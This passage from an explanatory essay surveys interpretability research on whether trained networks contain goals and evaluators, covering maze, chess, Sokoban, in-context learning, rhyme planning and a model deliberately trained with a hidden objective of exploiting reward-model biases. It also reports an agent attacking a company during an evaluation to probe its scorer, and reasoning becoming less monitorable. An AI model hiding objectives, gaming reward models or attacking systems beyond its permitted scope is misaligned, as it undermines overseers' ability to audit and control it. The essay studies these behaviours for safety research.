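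Mini and colleagues then edited a single number. They picked a spot in one cheese channel and set its value to 5.5, leaving the other 32,767 numbers at that layer alone. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the direct route of t steps to each target square and calculated

$$P_{\text{path}}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t},$$

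where π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the agent makes the right move at step i. This is an average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, it came to 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. A steady 0.7 per step gives only about a 3% chance of walking a ten-step route without a single deviation, so the control was far from complete. Targets far from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that Mini and colleagues did not find.

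Another of their experiments helps explain what the edits do. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the agent was moving. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference when cheese was already present did not make the agent more likely to go to it. The difference therefore seems to encode that there is cheese at a certain place rather than how much the agent values cheese, since one would expect adding more of that value to have some effect.

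The edits therefore resemble giving the agent a false belief about where the cheese is, without changing its objective. To change the objective, an experimenter would have to make the agent stop seeking the cheese while it still represents the cheese's location correctly.

Mini and colleagues came closer to this with a second difference, between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the same maze without one. Adding this difference drew the agent more strongly towards the corner. They suggest the network tracks the priority of going there. But the two mazes differ in layout, so the edit may instead make the network register a path that doesn't exist. Subtracting the difference did not make the agent any less likely to go to the corner.

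### Look-ahead in a chess network

The maze experiments did not test whether the network represents anything beyond the current maze. Chess allows a better test, because a move is often strong only because of the moves that follow it. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that feeds a policy head, which proposes moves, and a value head, which estimates who will win. The complete engine meets the strict definition by design, as do other chess programs that search.

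Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the policy network looks ahead in a single pass, without the tree search. Without search, the network is strong enough to reach a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not, since simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve these. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move.

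The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could interfere with one square at a time. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that changed the network's top move. They then copied the activity for one square from the altered board into a run on the original board, a technique called *activation patching*. If the network used information stored at that square, the probability it gave the correct move should fall. They measured the fall in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that probability.

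In layer 10, copying the activity for the square where the *third* move would land reduced the log odds of the *first* move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination leaves 61 squares. The most influential of these in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

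They also found a route for this information. An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that copies information between positions, here between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, and setting only the one between these two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

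The network also appears to work out some consequences of the third move. It has attention heads that follow the way knights, bishops or rooks move. If the third move was a rook move, for instance, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook landed. Blocking the heads that matched the moved piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

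This is good evidence that the network represents predicted outcomes, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. A network could represent only the best line, and so look ahead without having any candidates to choose from.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested a chess network on 609 puzzles that have two good first moves, each of which the network plays about half the time. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore seems to represent both lines, and their later moves affect which one it starts. Cruz also found weak traces of the seventh move.

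A network that scored both lines would behave this way if one of the scores fell. But the network could instead have learned two patterns, each of which raises the probability of its own first move, so that damaging one would leave the other ahead. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. They are stronger evidence that the network represents candidate lines than that it contains an evaluator.

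### Correct moves that the chess network discards

Later experiments showed that look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the *logit lens*, which applies the policy head to the activity at an earlier layer to show what move the network would output if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and found 8,648 of them, using nearly the same filters that gave 23,601 solved puzzles.

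Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was still working. What differed was the type of move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They measured how much each layer favours a feature c, such as the safety of the player's king, by

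$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m,$$

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, and Δc_m is the change in the feature if the player makes that move. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 30, the result is 14 − 9 = 5. The late layers did shift towards safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

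The outer objective does not explain the mistakes. The policy head learns to imitate the results of tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. A preference for safe moves probably worked well in the positions the network trained on, and the network also applied it in rare positions where it was wrong.

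The value head is even more informative about whether the network contains an evaluator. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimates for the positions after the correct move and after the move the network chose. It favoured the correct move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. So the network has a readable score that rates outcomes well, but, as in CoinRun, the policy head does not reliably choose moves by it.

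In the complete engine, the same value head does serve as an evaluator. The tree search applies it to many positions and, given enough time, finds the forgotten moves. Whether the value head counts as part of an inner objective therefore depends on whether the model is taken to be the network alone or the network and the program that runs it.

The preference for safety might come from a second evaluator that scores predicted positions, or from a tendency to avoid certain kinds of move. Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise account of how the network implements it. The result suggests that an inner search may not be enough to predict behaviour, because something else in the network can override the search even when it works properly.

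### How a Sokoban network makes a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network for such games. It is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what its actions will do. It has three layers, runs through them three times before every move, and keeps a memory from one move to the next. It solved 4.7% more levels when it had extra time to process the first image, which suggested that it was planning but did not show what happened inside the network.

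In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the network's memory. They trained some probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any, and others to predict the agent's own path. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, yet these probes did far better than ones given the raw board. When the agent had to wait for five moves before acting, the plans in its memory became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage as its plans became clearly readable.

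To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Adding these patterns in the third layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of levels. Random patterns of similar strength did so in 27.8% on average, though the rate varied enormously between patterns. In levels with two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% for the chosen patterns and 4.1% for random ones.

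Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained DRC network. They found that the plan can be read without probes. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory, 59 are *path channels*, most of which represent movement in a particular direction. A high value in a "right" channel at a given square means a box on that square will move right.

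The network builds a plan from both ends. Suppose a box stands four squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them. The network first activates a "right" channel near the box and the target. It then applies *plan extension kernels*, small sets of weights that carry activity from each square to its neighbours. Some kernels extend the path forwards from the box, and others extend it backwards from the target, until the two parts meet. Other signals stop the path from extending past the target.

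When there is a wall between the box and the target, the network places negative values at the wall, and the kernels carry these back along the path, deleting its last few steps. The kernels for turning have smaller weights than the ones for going straight, but once the straight path is gone, they can lead a new path round the wall. If two paths conflict, the one with higher activity suppresses the other.

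Several experiments support this account. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Editing the channels for box and agent movement changed the agent's action in 88.1% of cases. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks.

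### Whether the Sokoban network has an evaluator

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence for this evaluation, which they describe as qualitative, is a set of examples. In some, the network starts with an obvious route, drops it when it turns out to be blocked, and forms a longer one. In others, it changes which box should go to which target. The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found can explain at least the blocked-route examples without an evaluator, since negative values spreading back from a wall would delete the path.

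The best candidate for a score is the activity of the competing paths, which has three of the properties one would expect of an evaluator. It exists before the agent moves, the path with the higher activity wins, and the same rule applies wherever the boxes and targets are, because the kernels are the same at every square.

However, the same activity both predicts the box's path and decides between paths. A high value in a "right" channel means both that the box will go right and that this path is likely to be chosen over the others. Lowering the value to make the path less attractive also removes the path from the plan. The strict definition requires that the scores can be changed without changing the predictions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that here.

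The network also builds paths backwards from the target squares. An evaluator would instead use those squares to score a completed path, by checking where the box ends up. None of the steps that Taufeeque and colleagues list does this. The network does estimate its future reward, but it computes this estimate from the same final activity as the next move, so the estimate comes too late to guide that move.

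The Sokoban network is still closer to the strict definition than the guidance computer that solves one equation for its thrust, because it can represent two conflicting paths and select one. If an evaluator can be spread across several parts of a network, then the kernels, the target detectors and the competition between paths could together count as an evaluator. That seems a fair description of what they achieve, but it makes the evaluator almost the same thing as the planner. Researchers could not then read the objective separately from the rest of the network, and the prospect of doing so was one of the main attractions of the strict definition.

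### The difference between a target and an evaluator

| Network | Candidates | Predicted outcomes | Evaluator | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Not tested | Not tested | The critic scores positions, but the actor does not follow it | Not tested |
| Maze network | Not tested | Not tested | None identified, only the location of a target | Not tested |
| Leela's policy network | Two lines of play in some puzzles | Future moves and some of their consequences | The value head scores positions, but the policy head does not reliably follow it | Late layers can override the look-ahead |
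| Sokoban network | Competing paths | Where the boxes and the agent will go | No separate one, though path activity does some of the work | The more active path suppresses the other |

Under the loose definition, it is strong evidence of a goal if experimenters can move an agent's target by editing its network. If the maze agent walks to wherever the experimenters put the false cheese, "it goes to the cheese" predicts its behaviour in situations that nobody could create by rearranging the maze. Experimenters also learn where the network represents the target, which they could not learn by watching the agent. The evidence is weaker when the agent ignores the edit and goes to the corner, which suggests that it has at least one other goal.

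The same result shows less under the strict definition. A represented location specifies where something is, while an evaluator scores how good it would be to get there. Suppose an agent's evaluator gives 1 to reaching the cheese, 0.6 to reaching the corner and 0 to a dead end. Changing the cheese's represented location changes which route leads to the score of 1, but all three scores stay the same. To make the agent prefer the corner, an experimenter would have to change the scores.

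A map of the cheese could serve as an evaluator, depending on how the rest of the network uses it. The map would be scoring outcomes if the network predicted where each of several routes would end and took the route whose end point had the highest value on the map. But the network could also simply find the high point on the map and turn towards it. The edit to a single number would redirect the agent in both cases, so it doesn't show which of the two the network does.

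To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find activity that represents the end points of at least two routes, then raise the score of the worse route while leaving the network's representations of the cheese and the predicted end points unchanged. If the agent switched routes, the score would be functioning as an evaluator.

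## What has been found inside language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most of its training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. Experimenters first have to decide what would count as a candidate or an outcome, because a language model has no visible goal object that they can move, like the cheese in a maze. The clearest case of learned optimisation comes from small transformers trained on numbers instead of words.

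### Fitting a rule to the examples in a prompt

Language models can often do a task correctly after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, even though their weights stay the same. This is called *in-context learning*. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues studied how it might work by giving transformers prompts made of number pairs and asking for the missing half of the last pair.

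Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. If the hidden rule has the form y = wx, a learner could find w by gradient descent on the squared error over the N examples. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives this prediction for a new input x:

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i x).$$

A *linear attention layer*, a simplified form of the layers that move information around in a transformer, can compute exactly this sum. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, weights the matching answer by the result, and adds up the weighted answers. With η = 0.3, the two examples contribute 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24, and multiplying the total by 0.15 gives a prediction of 4.5. A second layer can take another step, which brings the prediction to about 5.6, closer to the correct answer of 6.

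Von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand which weights would make a layer perform gradient descent, then trained a layer in the usual way. Most of their prompts had ten examples with ten numbers in each input, and every prompt used a new random rule, so memorising one rule was no help. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the handmade ones. The trained layer also made the same kind of errors as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training. These shared errors are better evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent than equal accuracy on familiar tasks would be, because a different algorithm would probably have made different errors.

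The follow-up study used a task closer to that of a language model. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers simply to predict the next item in a sequence. In the basic version, each item s was a list of numbers that came from the previous item through a hidden matrix W, plus some noise, and every sequence had a new W. They proposed that the network builds its own estimate Φ of this matrix while reading, and improves it by lowering

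$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2 ,$$

which they call the mesa-objective. Φ exists only in the network's activity, so the network starts again with each new sequence.

To do this, the network must first pair each item with the one before it. A probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Other probes predicted the next item better from each successive layer, as one would expect if each layer took another optimisation step. The error of a 7-layer transformer fell along the sequence almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed algorithm, which the experimenters had tuned for its own best performance rather than to fit the network.

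The evidence counts against a simpler explanation, in which the network finds the most similar earlier item and copies whatever followed it. Copying works much less well as the items get longer, while fitting a matrix is barely affected. Copying also needs sharply non-linear attention, yet for long items, replacing any one attention layer after the first with a linear one made little difference.

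Later papers agree that the network fits a rule to its prompt but disagree about the algorithm it uses. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) supports a version of gradient descent that rescales its steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which also uses how quickly the slope changes.

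It is less clear how much of this applies to the language models people use. According to the 2022 paper, its findings are likely to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a layer that solves the fitting problem in a single step, and *MesaNet* (2025) reports language models of up to a billion weights that contain such a layer. The designers built the layer in, so these models are not evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

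### Whether a small internal loss is an objective

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. This is a reasonable use of the 2019 term, because training produced a procedure that nobody had programmed, and that procedure lowers the value of an identifiable function while the network runs. The result also weakens the claim that a single forward pass is too short for any optimisation.

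A layer that takes a gradient step may not count as searching, because it never has to compute the loss itself or compare two values of Φ. It gets the change in its prediction directly from the formula for the step, much as the guidance computer gets its thrust by solving an equation.

A more serious objection is that the network judges its estimate only by how well it fits numbers already in the prompt, so nothing that happens after it answers can affect the score. The network that approximates the square root of 2 was similar. A forum commenter used that network's function, (x² − 2)², to argue that the 2019 definition misses most of the danger, which comes from objectives that concern consequences. Another reader objected that on this view gradient descent would not be an optimiser. The commenter replied that it certainly is one, but that "most functions are perfectly safe to optimize".

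The commenter's distinction seems right. These transformers show that training can produce an optimiser inside a network, but they have no inner objective under the strict definition because they do not score outcomes. Finding out what a language model is trying to bring about requires different evidence.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming poems provide some evidence of planning, because the writer of a good line has to prepare for its last word. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

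The researchers broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to represent one recognisable concept. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted the feature for "green" or "rabbit" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases, often rewording the whole line to do so. In the poem about the carrot, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line-break token.

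These results are strong for the poems where such features were found, but those were only about half of the poems examined. The method may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged each model's activity over lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and over lines with another, such as "pain". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activity at a single token near the end of a new first line. Most models ended the second line with the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without this change.

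Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of a line leads up to its ending. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word and showed the models the rest without the first line. Even with nothing to rhyme with, the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading up to it.

Planning looks less common under stricter tests. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* requires a single representation to cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this condition in simple sentences; for example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones rarely plan far ahead.

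In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on the information there. This need not contradict Maar and colleagues, who could also intervene at the last word of the first line, where most models may keep the information they use.

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" represent two candidates, and suppressing one leads the model to choose the other. How strongly each feature is active therefore affects the choice, much as it did for competing paths in the Sokoban network. But the experiments do not show that the model scores the candidates. An evaluator would have to predict how each line would turn out and rate the results. The "rabbit" feature may be more active just because the first line mentions a carrot. Inserting "green" gives the model a new target without changing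 what it treats as a good line.

Under the loose definition, ending a line with a certain word is a goal, because the model writes the line differently when experimenters change the word. The goal is very small and lasts for about eight words.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a more lasting objective into a model so that they could study it. The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

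Marks and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents that described biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. During this training, the model also began to act on biases that it had encountered only in the documents. For example, the documents described reward models as favouring poems with an extra verse about the poem itself, and the model started adding such verses although it had never been trained to write them. This behaviour is predictable if the model does whatever reward models are supposed to favour, but not from a list of the habits it was trained on. That makes a good case that the model has an objective in the loose sense.

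Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity down into features. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find the objective.

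The successful teams had reason to think there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that spelled out the biases. Auditors would usually lack both advantages. An objective that arose by accident would leave no such documents, so the experiment is better evidence about finding planted objectives than about finding accidental ones. The fourth team's failure also shows the risk that an audit will miss an objective and give false assurance.

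The Anthropic researchers who studied rhymes later found a feature for reward-model biases in the same model. When they suppressed it together with several related features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In another test, the model continued an answer about law schools. In 50 samples without the suppression, it went on to recommend calling the emergency services 42% of the time and voting 56% of the time. With the suppression, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

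By contrast, when a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate" mostly because of features for things like herbs, which had nothing to do with reward models. Training had rewarded chocolate directly and seems to have built a habit. The bias features still contributed, since suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". A model can therefore act partly on a general objective and partly on habits that once served it, even within a single answer.

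The experiments also help place this objective between the two definitions. The model represents what reward models supposedly score highly, and this representation affects what it writes. But an evaluator would predict how a reward model would score a possible answer. The researchers did not show that the model compares answers in this way, and the features were active regardless of the conversation's topic.

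### Measuring how consistent the mistakes are

Marks and colleagues knew what objective their model was supposed to have. Researchers who lack that knowledge about an ordinary model can start by checking whether its mistakes have anything in common. An agent that pursues the wrong goal should consistently err in the same direction, while one with no stable goal might err differently each time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn this idea into a measure. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

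$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

The bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and the variance is how much its results differ from each other. For example, suppose an agent should stop at position 0 on a line.

| Where the agent stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
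| always at 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| at 2 and 4 equally often | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| at −3 and 3 equally often | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first agent behaves as if its goal were to be at 3. The last agent has the same total error but doesn't favour any particular wrong place.

Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and the number of actions they took. It was also higher among long attempts at a question than among short attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family, larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, but the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

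In one experiment that bears directly on mesa-optimisation, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to imitate, step by step, an optimiser moving towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias shrank faster than variance. They conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it over many steps. However, imitating an optimiser is not enough to make a transformer one, because it can learn which step usually comes next without evaluating the function.

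They also divide the bias into two parts, which correspond to the inner and outer alignment problems. They expect the outer part to make up most of the bias in very capable models if the training objective is badly specified.

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum essay, argues that the paper's measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A rock is perfectly coherent by this measure because it always does the same thing. A model that rarely fails, but fails in varied ways, counts as extremely incoherent even though it could be pursuing a goal very effectively. The essay adds that the small transformers in the optimiser experiment had a large bias because they lacked skill, so their bias is not evidence of a different goal.

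A reply from the paper's side accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about longer reasoning. It suggests that, for many questions, a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can. The extra variety in answers would then come from the questions, so it would not be evidence about the models.

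Even without these problems, the measure could miss a stable objective, because it covers one task at a time and requires a known right answer, while an objective may be visible mainly across tasks. The model with the hidden objective added a verse to a poem, chocolate to a soup and advice about voting to a list of law schools. Someone who measured each task separately could find varied mistakes in all three and overlook what they had in common.

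### Search in written reasoning

So far the question has mostly been what happens inside the network, but many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these *reasoning models* to reason at length in text. Maar and colleagues call planning *implicit* when the plan exists only in the network's activity and *explicit* when the model writes it down.

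A model's written reasoning can contain every part of a search. Asked to repair a program, a model might write that one change would fix the error but break the login page, while another would fix it safely, so it will make the second change. This text contains two candidates, a predicted outcome for each, a judgement of those outcomes and a choice. A researcher who examined only a single pass through the network could miss this search.

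In one way, written reasoning makes the strict definition easier to test. An experimenter can stop the model halfway, rewrite its predictions so that the second change breaks the login page and the first is safe, and let the model continue. If it now makes the first change, the written predictions affect its choice. To test the evaluator separately, the experimenter would change only the judgement, for example by adding that a broken login page does not matter.

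Such a test is necessary because the text may only justify a choice the model has already made. In that case, the written comparison has no influence on the choice, and any real selection took place inside the network. Maar and colleagues point to earlier findings that models nudged towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that supports it. Researchers may also find the text harder to rely on in future, since OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports reduced monitorability of that model's written reasoning.

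Part of the procedure can also lie outside the model. Hägele and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini answer the same questions many times and averaged its answers in groups. As expected, the variance fell in proportion to group size, to about a sixteenth for groups of 16, while the bias stayed the same. The combined system's mistakes were therefore more consistent than those of the model alone, although the weights were identical. They note that averaging would rarely work for actions in the world, because an agent usually cannot go back and try again.

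### Whose objective it is

A language model can write as different characters depending on the prompt, such as a helpful assistant or a poisoner in a crime novel. The poisoner may work steadily towards a murder, and the network must represent that aim in some form to write his lines well. But it may represent the aim only as a fact about the character, like his age or accent.

This matters under both definitions. Under the loose one, the model's output is directed at a goal for as long as the model plays that part, and a new prompt can replace the goal with its opposite. Under the strict one, if the network contained a circuit that worked out what somebody with a given aim would do by comparing their options, the search would be in the weights but the aim would come from the prompt. Calling this aim the network's own objective would be misleading, even if the circuit met every condition for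 an evaluator.

In the model with the hidden objective, the main feature for reward-model biases was active in all 100 short messages that the researchers formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. When they presented the same messages as plain text, it was active in only one, which asked for a poem. Training had apparently attached the objective to the assistant character. An auditor who examined the network only on plain text would probably have missed the objective, and one who examined only conversations might have thought it governed everything the network did.

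Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act as optimisers. They argue that this is hard because almost none of the possible systems would optimise a fixed objective. The forum essay replies that almost none of them would write grammatical English either, yet training easily produces models that do. Developers who want agents that can finish long projects are also pushing their models to pursue a goal steadily.

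When agents already act in the world, investigators tend to ask about the system as it ran. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the loose definition this way in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It reported that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

To find out whether such a motive belongs to a character or to the network as a whole, experimenters could keep the task the same and change the role. If a model adds verses about the poem whether it is playing an assistant, playing a pirate or continuing plain text, the tendency is probably a general feature of the network. If it does so only as the assistant, they have learned what that character pursues and would have to test other roles separately.
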